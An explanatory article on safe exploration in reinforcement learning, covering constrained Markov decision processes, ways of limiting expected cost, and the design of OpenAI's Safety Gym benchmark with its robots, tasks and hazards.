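# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and the Safety Gym benchmark

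## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and gradually favouring those that bring high reward. It has to try actions before it knows what they do, and some may do serious harm. *Safe exploration* is the problem of avoiding that harm while the program is still learning. In November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that measures how well learning programs handle this problem.

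### A robot arm that learns to assemble widgets

OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a robot arm in a factory that learns to assemble widgets. The program that controls the arm is the agent. At each moment the arm and its surroundings are in some state, which includes details such as the angles of the joints, the positions of the parts on the bench, and whether anybody is standing nearby. The agent picks an action, here a set of motor commands, and a new state follows. The agent also receives a reward, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes, say 1 for every finished widget and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to reset, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that run. Learning means changing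 the policy to increase the expected return.

At first the policy is useless because the agent does not know which motor commands produce a widget. So it explores by trying actions that do not look best on present information, to find out whether they are better than they look. A common method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With ε at 0.05 and ten decisions a second, the arm makes a random movement about every two seconds. Early in training it may flail and hit someone. OpenAI concedes that a fence would be enough for this arm, but a system that works under a wide range of conditions will not always have room for one.

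*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out a research agenda for the field, points out that more sophisticated exploration methods could do more damage than random actions. These methods follow one exploratory plan over a long stretch, and a bad plan carried out consistently gets further.

### Three demands that are easy to confuse

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return while ensuring reasonable performance or respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition allows for different safety goals. The factory's owner might want only a safe final policy, so that the arm hits nobody once training is over. The owner might also want few violations during training, where a violation is any breach of the safety requirement.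 Or the owner might want no catastrophes, meaning irreversible harm, from the first movement on.

A robot arm can end training with a safe policy even if it injured forty workers in its first month and nobody afterwards. It can also have few violations and still cause a catastrophe, for example if it injures only one worker in a year of training and that worker dies.

A safety guarantee for a learning algorithm may cover only the policy it ends with, not the policies it runs while learning. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) study language models that learn from people's judgments of how helpful and how harmless their answers are. They observe that a popular family of algorithms can reach an acceptable policy but break the harmlessness limits on the way. They instead require every policy the algorithm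 runs to stay within the limits, including the slightly altered policies it runs only to find out which change would help. In their experiments, the new method never crossed a limit, while the older method crossed limits repeatedly but came closer to the best attainable reward. Even this requirement does not rule out catastrophe, because it applies to a policy's average harmlessness, and a policy with a good average can still produce one terrible answer.

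### Why an agent needs to know something in advance

An agent that must never cause a catastrophe may be unable to find the best way to do its task. Suppose it controls a robot arm and has never tried a certain swing, which would double widget output in one factory but rupture a gas line and cause an explosion in another. Until the arm makes the swing, the agent has seen the same things in both factories, so it behaves the same way in both. If it tries the swing, it blows up the second factory, and if it never does, it misses the better method in the first. A cleverer learning rule can't solve this, because the agent can tell the factories apart only by making the swing.

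Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, discuss this as the "Heaven or Hell problem" and conclude that any meaningful guarantee needs an additional assumption. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem "hopeless" if an agent can learn only by trying actions directly.

An agent needs prior knowledge to avoid disasters while it learns. To stay safe by doing nothing, it has to know that doing nothing is safe, and for an arm holding an engine block over somebody's head it may not be. A better strategy is to watch for the milder events that often precede disasters, such as a small leak before an explosion. But the agent can use the leak as a warning only if someone has already built in the idea that small leaks and explosions go together.

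Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result for agents that never stop exploring. They consider agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, since it can never rule out having missed a rare opportunity. If the environment does not offer near-perfect reward for ever, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. To avoid this outcome, Cohen and colleagues give up the guarantee of optimality in every environment and propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to perform at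 least about as well as the mentor.

Having a mentor does not guarantee safety either. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, each step has some probability of passing without catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Even a 0.999 chance at each step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They get a better result only by assuming, roughly, that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a family of rules simple enough to learn. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, while its requests for help become increasingly rare.

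### How much evidence an accident-free record gives

Trial and error is also a slow way to confirm that something is safe. Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has gone well in every patient so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After *n* trials without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. Being 95% confident that the accident rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an accident.

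If the accident rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. For *p* = 0.001, the exact formula gives 2,995 trials, rounded up. For *p* = one in a million, it gives about three million.

The rule assumes that trials are independent, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, and that the accident rate stays the same. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so 3,000 accident-free runs with one policy are weak evidence about the next. The test itself is also dangerous. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 trials carry a 95% chance of at least one accident. That may be tolerable when an accident means minor damage to a product, but when it means a death, confidence in the agent's safety has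 to come from something other than counting accident-free trials.

### What designers can supply

Methods of safe exploration differ mainly in what they take as known before learning begins.

- A model of the danger. The designer specifies which states are unsafe, or how the machine responds to each action, and the agent can then rule actions out without trying them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.
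- A simulator. The agent can crash there as often as it likes, but the real machine will behave somewhat differently. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, allow for this by putting an upper bound on the mismatch and looking for a policy that stays safe for any mismatch within the bound.
- A safe policy. Many plants already have a basic controller that works, if not very well. A cautious policy of this kind, which the agent has before it starts learning online and can fall back on, is a safe prior policy. Chen and colleagues assume one too, remarking that "Safe exploration needs a safe starting point". *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where nobody has such a policy: the algorithm spends an opening phase estimating one, and with high probability all its violations fall within that phase. This is good news for anyone who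 wants few violations, and no help at all to anyone who cannot afford one.
- A human supervisor, who demonstrates the task, answers questions or vetoes actions. García and Fernández point to the weak spot of demonstrations, which is what the agent should do in a state that no demonstration covers. Vetoes have a different one: the agent may explore too much, or too fast, for anybody to check.
- Smoothness, the assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can either act or abstain, and that starts from one familiar situation in which acting pays. If the reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then at distance *x* from the familiar situation the agent cannot lose more than *Lx*, so it can afford to experiment close to home. If every situation it meets is far away, they prove, no cautious way of learning exists, and it should abstain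 every time.

Sometimes very little prior knowledge is enough to explore safely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The person needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer.

### From a gas turbine to an island

In an early formal treatment, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens wanted agents that could learn to run a plant without damaging it. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. A state is critical if such a policy exists but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

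Their test case, a simplified gas turbine, shows why they needed the supercritical category. More fuel produces more power, but it also strengthens a vibration in the combustion chamber, called humming, which can wreck the machine. At each step the agent can raise the fuel level *f* by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it unchanged, on a scale from 0 to 1. The humming *h* then becomes 2*f* times its previous value, with a minimum of *f*/5. The reward is 4*f*² − ((*h* − *f*/5)/5)², and any step with a reward below −1 counts as fatal.

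At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 1, the reward is about 3.2, far above the 1.166 that the optimal policy averages, but the turbine can no longer be saved. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step, the humming grows by a factor of 1.7, then 1.6, then 1.5, and on the sixth step it reaches 8.9 and the reward drops to about −1.65. An agent that evaluates states only by their current reward will rate this one highly. Hans and colleagues therefore had their agent estimate the worst reward still to come, and gave it a backup policy that leads from critical states back to safe ones. In both of their experiments, the agent explored much of the turbine's range without a fatal transition.

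García and Fernández surveyed the existing work in 2015. They sorted it into methods that change what the agent maximises, for instance by giving weight to the worst outcome, and methods that change how it explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. They wrote that ordinary exploration methods are mostly "blind to the risk of actions". A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described safe exploration as arguably the most studied problem on its list, and called for a suite of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm but a clever agent could predict the danger.

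In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind built a suite of grid worlds no larger than ten cells by ten. Only one of the tasks is about safe exploration. The agent is a robot that has to cross an island to a goal, and stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, which it should keep above zero "even during learning". Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned the route, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither could use the distance signal, so the result measures plain trial and error, not methods designed for safety.

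*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) later tested four language models on the island task. The models saw the grid as text, with a list of available actions and no explanation of the rules. Without any training on the task, they averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 points, where the maximum is roughly 45. They probably did well because they already knew from their training text that water is dangerous to robots, so they didn't have to learn this by falling in. That text may also have covered this very task, which is why Çağatan and Zhao withheld any description of it. All four models did badly on another task in the suite, which moves the gap in a lake of lava. GPT-5-mini recognised the lava but sometimes walked into it because it misjudged whether it was lined up with the gap.

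### Why simulators hid the problem

The robot on the island could break 100 times because the program put it back at the start each time. Most of reinforcement learning's successes also came in simulators, where a mistake has no real consequences, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei note in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. Much of the theory likewise assumes that the agent can recover from a crash. Plaut and colleagues observe that it typically assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent is reset at the start of every episode.

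Resetting the environment does not undo a worker's injury. Ray and colleagues expected harm during training to become a problem again as training moved out of simulators, because simulators are hardest to build where they are most needed, for very complex systems and anything that involves people. This has partly happened. Wendl and colleagues let their agent learn online on physical hardware, and people may read or use a language model's output while the model is still being trained.

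Researchers in 2019 had no common way to compare methods for safe exploration. Ray and colleagues noted that the AI Safety Gridworlds had only one task for it, and that different papers used different environments and measures. They defined safety as a limit on expected cost, using a constrained Markov decision process, and scored an agent's behaviour during training separately from its final policy. Safety Gym is a simulator, so its collisions cause no real harm, but the benchmark counts every collision from the first step of training.

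## Stating safety as a limit on expected cost

Ray and colleagues adopted an existing framework, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and proposed that the whole field standardise on it. In a CMDP, the agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected cost within a limit that the designer sets. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs is the usual reference. The definition has hardly changed since, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states the problem this way.

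### The formal definition

An ordinary Markov decision process specifies a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a probability that this action leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that the probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A CMDP adds a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), which records harm, and a budget *d*. Let *R* be the return of an episode and *C* the sum of its costs. The problem is then to find the policy that

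maximises E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*,

where E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

A designer can use several costs with a budget for each, such as one for collisions and another for electricity use. Ray and colleagues used a single cost in their experiments. It is 1 at any step where the agent does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so *C* is the number of unsafe steps in an episode.

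Much of the theory also discounts costs, multiplying a cost *t* steps into the episode by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. This weighting is odd for collisions, and Ray and colleagues left their costs undiscounted.

### Why not subtract the harm from the reward?

An alternative to limiting expected cost is to subtract a penalty for harm from the agent's reward. The designer picks a penalty λ per unit of cost, and the agent maximises E[*R*] − λE[*C*], which is an ordinary unconstrained reinforcement learning problem.

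Ray and colleagues object to using a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour for two reasons. First, the designer cannot work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not limit the harm done during training.

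The complaint about choosing the penalty is well founded, as the example below shows. But a constraint does less to prevent harm during training than Ray and colleagues suggest. The constraint E[*C*] ≤ *d* defines which policies are acceptable, but it gives the agent no way to stay among them before it has learned what causes cost. The learning algorithm has to provide that. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP does not by itself describe how to explore within the limits.

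They also appeal to engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. Safety requirements usually have what they call a "saturation point", past which reducing the hazard further no longer makes the system usefully safer. In a CMDP, this point is the budget *d*. A penalty has no such point, so it keeps rewarding the agent for every further reduction, even when the reduction isn't useful.

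Ray and colleagues conjecture that keeping cost separate from reward might also make it reusable. A reward for assembling widgets is little help in teaching a robot to assemble doodads, but a cost for striking a person applies to both jobs. This assumes that the cost was specified correctly, which separating it from the reward does not ensure.

### A safe route and a shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The safe route gives a reward of 10 at no cost. The shortcut gives a reward of 20 but includes 100 unsafe steps, so its cost is 100. The designer sets a cost budget of 25.

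If the robot takes the shortcut with probability *p*, its expected return is 10 + 10*p* and its expected cost is 100*p*. The budget therefore allows any *p* up to 0.25. Since the expected return rises with *p*, the best policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 12.5.

If a fixed penalty λ replaces the budget, the robot maximises 10 + (10 − 100λ)*p*. This is linear in *p*, so the best choice is at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1. With a penalty below 0.1, the robot always takes the shortcut and incurs four times the budgeted cost. With a penalty above 0.1, it never takes the shortcut and gives up 2.5 of return that the budget would have allowed. At exactly 0.1, every value of *p* gives the same result, so the penalty does not favour *p* = 0.25.

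*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, gives the general reason. An agent with a single reward always has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. Any single reward that makes taking the shortcut a quarter of the time optimal must make always taking it and never taking it optimal too. The post presents this as an argument against Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal.

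Suppose that, instead of choosing between two routes, the robot can choose how close to the danger it goes, and that accepting a cost of *c* gives it a return of 10 + √*c*. A penalty of λ then leads the robot to a cost of 1/(4λ²), so a penalty of 0.1 produces a cost of 25. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) points out that each choice of penalties has its own optimal solution, and here a penalty of 0.1 gives the solution that meets a limit of 25. But to find that penalty, the designer has to know how much the return rises with each unit of cost, which is part of what the agent is meant to learn. If the return is really 10 + 2√*c*, the same penalty produces a cost of 100, whereas setting the limit directly at 25 produces a cost of 25 with either return. Because the right penalty isn't known in advance, practical algorithms adjust it during training.

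*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more lifelike example. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a third place, which we can call its base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. Choosing between the two options with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

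No fixed rewards for the three places reliably produce this behaviour. If a region gives more reward than the base, the robot stays permanently in the region with the highest reward. If both regions give less than the base, it returns to base every other step, which leaves half its time for two regions that should get two thirds. If all three give the same reward, every schedule earns the same total.

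An optimal policy needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that a problem with *M* constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most *M* more actions than a policy without randomness. With one budget, the robot chooses at random between two actions in at most one state. It can also randomize before it sets out, by drawing one policy at random from a list and following it for the whole episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) calls this a mixed policy.

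Even so, it is hard to defend a machine that chooses at random whether to do something dangerous. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives accountability and explainability as reasons engineers may refuse to randomise, for example in autonomous driving. If they refuse, the delivery robot must always take the safe route. In larger problems, even determining whether a policy without randomness can meet the limits is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a fast general method.

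### Other ways to write the limit

The budget on expected cost is only one possible constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven. Some limit an average or a probability, and others must hold almost surely (with probability 1). Ray and colleagues also mention one outside the seven, a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes.

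The table applies the main kinds to the delivery robot, with *cₜ* for the cost at step *t*. The thresholds of 0.05 and 10% are arbitrary.

| Kind of limit | Formula | Share of trips by the shortcut | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[*C*] ≤ 25 | 25% | 12.5 |
| Chance constraint | P(*C* > 25) ≤ 0.05 | 5% | 10.5 |
| Conditional value at risk | E[*C* in the worst 10% of episodes] ≤ 25 | 2.5% | 10.25 |
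| Per state | E[*c*(*s*, *a*)] ≤ 0.05 in every state *s* the robot reaches | none | 10 |
| Almost-sure total | P(*C* ≤ 25) = 1 | none | 10 |
| Almost-sure per step | P(*cₜ* = 0) = 1 at every step *t* | none | 10 |

A chance constraint limits how often an episode's cost exceeds the threshold, but not by how much. Conditional value at risk accounts for the size of the excess by averaging the cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. If the robot takes the shortcut on 2.5% of its trips, these trips make up a quarter of the worst tenth, so the worst tenth has an average cost of 25.

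The expectation in the per-state limit covers only the actions the policy might choose in that one state, so the robot cannot offset a dangerous corner with a long safe corridor. Every step on the shortcut has a cost of 1 whatever the robot does, which means the robot cannot take the shortcut under this limit.

An almost-sure limit on total cost still permits some harm, as long as no episode's total exceeds the limit. A third route with 20 unsafe steps would satisfy this limit but violate the almost-sure limit on each step.

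An almost-sure limit on total cost can be restated as an almost-sure limit on each step. The robot keeps track of its remaining budget, starting at 25 and subtracting 1 for each unsafe step, and the next cost must not exceed what remains. Wachi and colleagues use this method to show that a per-step limit whose threshold may change over time covers the other almost-sure limits in their survey. An almost-sure limit also removes the need for much of the theory specific to constrained problems. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* shows that a problem with an almost-sure limit on total discounted loss can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process.

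Strict limits usually reduce return, as they do in the table, and may be impossible to meet. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that may incur a cost of at most 0.1 at the next step when every available action has a cost of 0.5. To rule out such situations, they assume that the agent has an emergency stop that takes it back to the start, and that the best policy always stays below the limits by some margin. An emergency stop is reasonable to expect in a laboratory, but much less so for a vehicle in fast traffic.

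The formula also does not specify when the limit must hold. According to the survey, algorithms that limit a total cost usually aim to be safe only after training converges, while those that impose an almost-sure limit on each step typically try to guarantee safety during training too. For safe exploration, this difference in timing matters at least as much as the choice of formula.

### What an average hides

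One robot might take 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step episode. Another might take none in 39 episodes out of 40 and be unsafe at all 1,000 steps of the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 25, so they are equally safe under a CMDP with that limit.

The second robot reaches a cost of 1,000 as often as the budget allows. By Markov's inequality, the probability that *C* reaches 1,000 is at most E[*C*]/1,000, which is one in 40 here. The chance constraint from the table would not rule out this robot either, since only 2.5% of its episodes go over the threshold. A limit on conditional value at risk would, because the worst tenth of its episodes have an average cost of 250. The robot may also look perfect in a short test, since there is a 36% chance that 40 episodes in a row contain no unsafe step.

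A budget of 25 also permits harm in every episode. The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. This follows from Boole's inequality, and Wachi and colleagues use it in their survey. A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain any harm, but a budget of 25 puts no limit on that share because a probability is never more than 1.

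A limit on the average can also shift harm from one place to another. Suppose the robot makes half of its deliveries in a building with no hazards and the other half in a building with the safe route and the shortcut. The overall average stays at 25 if the second building's average is 50, so the robot takes the shortcut on half of its trips there. People in that building face twice the harm they would face if the robot worked only there, because its trips in the hazard-free building lower the overall average.

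Bellman's principle of optimality requires that, wherever an agent is partway through an optimal plan, the rest of the plan is optimal from there. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that when limits apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate this principle. Limits on what happens in each individual run do not cause this violation.

### Which harms suit a budget

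An average is a reasonable measure when harm adds up, as it does with tyre wear or electricity use. If the shortcut wears down the robot's tyres, 100 units of wear on one trip and none on the next three cost the owner as much as 25 units on each of the four. The owner both pays for the tyres and collects the extra return, and so can decide whether the trade is worth it.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) call limits on such things soft constraints. One of their examples is a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out, but a limit on expected consumption doesn't ensure this. If the battery holds 25 units and the robot needs 100 units on a quarter of its trips and none on the rest, it needs 25 units on average but gets stranded on a quarter of its trips. Limiting the expected total is suitable for the energy bill, but the robot will only avoid getting stranded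 if the battery limit holds with probability 1.

A limit on expected cost lets safe episodes offset harmful ones, but a person whom the robot injures on Monday gains nothing from an uneventful Tuesday and usually gets no share of the extra return. The best policy also uses the full cost budget of 25 whenever more harm would bring more reward. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues similarly argue that NASA's engineers do not want a Mars rover that is safe only on average, because a single violation may be catastrophic.

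When any cost would be catastrophic, Wagner and colleagues reject positive budgets and require that the probability of ever incurring a cost be zero. Costs are never negative, so this is the same as requiring E[*C*] = 0, and good episodes cannot offset a bad one. The requirement applies only to the deployed policy. They assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, so they do not address safe exploration.

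A budget of zero also weakens the argument against penalties, because the delivery robot must then never take the shortcut, and any penalty above 0.1 achieves that. In this example, fixed penalties fail only for intermediate budgets, which are the least suited to injuries. The remaining objection, from Ray and colleagues, is the practical one that an agent facing a very severe penalty may fail to learn the task.

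For a robot that works among people, however, an expected cost of zero is rarely attainable. Even if it drives carefully along a corridor, somebody may step out of a doorway into its path. Its designer has to decide what probability of injury is tolerable, and can set that as the limit on a separate cost that counts injuries, perhaps one in a million per episode. The chance of any injury is at most the expected number of injuries, so a limit this small gives a useful bound on that chance.

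## How a Safety Gym environment works

Safety Gym applies the constrained framework to simulated obstacle courses. A robot earns reward for a task, such as driving to a target, and incurs cost for touching or entering things it should avoid. Researchers can build their own courses from a set of parts or use the 27 that OpenAI supplies. The name of a ready-made environment gives its robot, task and difficulty level. For example, in PointGoal1 the Point robot does the Goal task at level 1.

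In PointGoal1, a small robot drives around a flat area three metres square. It has to reach a green circle, and each time it does, a new one appears somewhere else. Eight blue circles on the floor are hazards, and a small block called a vase stands among them. At each of the episode's 1,000 steps, the agent receives sensor readings and chooses an action. The simulator then computes the result and returns a reward and a cost.

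### What the robot senses

The agent receives 60 numbers at each step. Twelve come from sensors in the robot's body, which measure its acceleration, velocity, rate of turning and orientation. The other 48 describe the surroundings. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a documentation page for a later version of the benchmark, lists three lidars with 16 readings each: one for the goal, one for hazards and one for vases.

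By default, Safety Gym uses pseudo-lidar, a simplified substitute for lidar that calculates its readings from objects' known positions instead of bouncing laser light off them to measure distance. It divides the circle around the robot into 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees. If *x* is the distance in metres to the centre of the nearest object in a sector, the reading is (3 − *x*)/3, with a minimum of 0. A hazard 2.7 metres away gives 0.1, and one 0.3 metres away gives 0.9.

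Part of each reading also appears in the neighbouring sectors, so that the readings do not jump when an object crosses from one sector to the next. Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* gives an example in which three adjacent sectors read 0.085, 0.934 and 0.848. The middle number is the true reading. The outer two split it according to the object's position, which here is 91% of the way across the middle sector, towards the one that reads 0.848.

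In PointGoal1, these observations are less local and less like a real robot's than Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* suggests. The lidar reaches three metres, so a robot in the middle of the area senses everything in it. Each lidar also detects only one kind of object, so a vase never hides the hazard behind it.

Each type of object has its own lidar, so the agent doesn't have to recognise what it senses. A real robot might mistake a hole for a shadow, but a hazard never appears on the vase lidar. The agent does have to learn which of the 60 numbers are related to cost. After that, it can use a very simple rule to detect when it is inside a hazard. The hazards in PointGoal1 have a radius of 0.2 metres, so the robot is inside one exactly when at least one hazard reading is 0.933 or higher.

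### From action to reward and cost

The agent responds with two numbers between −1 and 1. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, one number sets the forward or backward force on the Point robot and the other sets how fast it turns. The physics simulator, MuJoCo, then applies this action for ten small time steps and calculates the resulting motion and contacts.

The reward at each step is the number of metres the robot has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 if it has arrived. A robot that starts a step 1.00 metres from the goal and ends it 0.98 metres away gets a reward of 0.02. This is a dense reward, meaning it gives feedback at every step. A sparse reward would be given only on arrival, leaving an untrained robot with almost nothing to learn from. Ray and colleagues let users choose either kind but use dense rewards throughout the benchmark.

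The robot loses reward when it moves away from the goal, so gains and losses along a winding route cancel out. If a goal with a radius of 0.3 metres appears 1.5 metres away, the robot earns about 1.2 for closing the distance and 1 for arriving, whichever route it takes. The only incentive to cut through hazards is to save time, since a robot that makes many detours reaches fewer goals in 1,000 steps.

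To work out the cost, the simulator measures the distance from the robot's centre to the centre of each hazard. *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), a GitHub repository that contains a copy of Safety Gym's code alongside a later learning algorithm, shows the calculation. The code first computes how deep inside the hazard the robot is, then replaces any positive number with 1. This indicator cost records whether something unsafe happened but not how bad it was, so a step just inside a hazard's edge incurs the same cost as a step at its centre.

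The cost increases with the time a robot spends inside a hazard. At 0.02 metres per step, a robot that drives straight across the middle spends about 20 steps there and incurs a cost of about 20. At twice the speed, it would incur about 10. A robot is therefore penalised less for crossing a hazard quickly than for crossing it slowly, even though crossing a real hazard such as a wet floor quickly would be more dangerous.

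When an environment has several kinds of unsafe element, the simulator returns a cost for each kind and an aggregate cost. A robot that enters a hazard and hits a vase in the same step adds 1 to the aggregate, not 2.

The environment returns the reward in the usual place and the costs in a supplementary record called `info`. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can ignore this record and run unchanged, which makes it easy to compare with algorithms that use the costs. Ray and colleagues chose the cost limit of 25 for their own experiments, and the environment does not set one.

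### Violations do no damage

A robot can drive through a hazard without slowing down or breaking, because *engine.py*, the file that builds and runs the environments, switches off collisions for hazards. One of the tests in zifanwu's copy of the code sends the Point robot straight ahead through a hazard and passes only if the robot both incurs a cost and reaches the goal.

The episode continues no matter how many violations occur. It ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier in the rare cases when the physics simulation fails or the program cannot find room for a new goal.

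In environments where vases carry a cost, the robot incurs it while it touches a vase or while a vase is moving. The cost returns to zero once contact and movement stop, even though the vase is no longer where it was. The code has a setting that would continue the cost while the vase remains displaced, but its default value is zero.

This arrangement keeps safety out of the reward. In the island environment of AI Safety Gridworlds, stepping into the water ended the episode, so an agent that maximized only reward still had an incentive to avoid it. In PointGoal1, such an agent has no incentive to avoid hazards. If a robot collects goals quickly and still steers around the hazards, its algorithm must be using the cost signal.

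Safety Gym leaves out the hardest part of safe exploration, which is avoiding catastrophes while learning. An agent can enter hazards thousands of times, learn from every visit and carry on as before. The benchmark can still test whether an agent keeps its violations few.

### Three robots and three tasks

Point is the easiest robot to steer because it has one control for turning and another for driving. Car has two wheels with a motor each and a third that rolls freely, so its agent must coordinate both motors even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, two at the hip and one at the knee, so its agent must choose 12 numbers at every time step. The agent must also learn to walk while surrounded by things it should not touch. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random actions should keep it upright and move it around a little, which gives the learning algorithm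 some initial movement to improve.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the scale of the robots' actions was set partly by hand. This matters for methods that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, because the scale determines which safe action is nearest.

The three tasks are:

- Goal, in which the robot drives or walks to a series of target circles.
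- Button, in which several buttons stand around the area and the robot must touch the highlighted one. The goal lidar picks out the right button, while another lidar shows all of them. After a correct press, the program picks the next target at once. For the following ten steps the lidar for all the buttons reads zero and touching a wrong button costs nothing, so the robot has time to move off the button it has just pressed.
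- Push, in which the robot pushes a yellow box into a target circle. It earns dense reward for getting closer to the box and for getting the box closer to the target. Point has a small square on its front to help with this.

Steering is harder in Push than in Goal because the robot has to get behind the box. But the cost calculation checks only the robot, so the box can slide through a hazard or bump into a pillar without adding to the cost.

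### Five things to avoid

Safety Gym's five unsafe elements differ in how they move and whether they block the robot.

| Element | How it behaves | What incurs cost | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that blocks nothing | The robot's centre is inside it | Steer around something that will not stop it |
| Vase | A light block that slides when hit | The robot touches it, or it is moving | Leave enough room for its own body |
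| Pillar | A fixed cylinder | The robot touches it | Find a way around without getting stuck against it |
| Wrong button | A small fixed sphere | The robot touches it while it is not the target | Avoid an object that may be the next target |
| Gremlin | A block that moves by itself | The robot touches it | Stay out of the path of a moving object |

The cost of a collision does not depend on its force. Brushing a pillar for one step incurs the same cost as ramming it for one step, and the agent incurs a cost for a gremlin only when they touch.

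Gremlins are obstacles that move in circles with a radius of 0.3 metres. At time *t* in simulated seconds, the code sets each gremlin's displacement from the centre of its circle to 0.3 × (sin *t*, cos *t*), so a lap takes 2π (about 6.3) seconds and all the gremlins move in step. The robot can knock a gremlin off course by running into it, but gremlins don't respond to where the robot is going, so they are not agents themselves.

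Gremlins still pose a difficulty because the lidar shows where one is but not which way it is moving. Ray and colleagues used neural networks with no memory of earlier steps, so their agents could not work out the direction by comparing successive readings and had to keep their distance on every side of a gremlin.

### Twenty-seven environments

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and three difficulty levels into 27 environments. The nine at level 0 contain no unsafe elements and are for debugging, because an algorithm that cannot get Doggo to a goal across an empty floor will not do better among hazards. Researchers compare methods on the 18 environments at levels 1 and 2, which have constraints.

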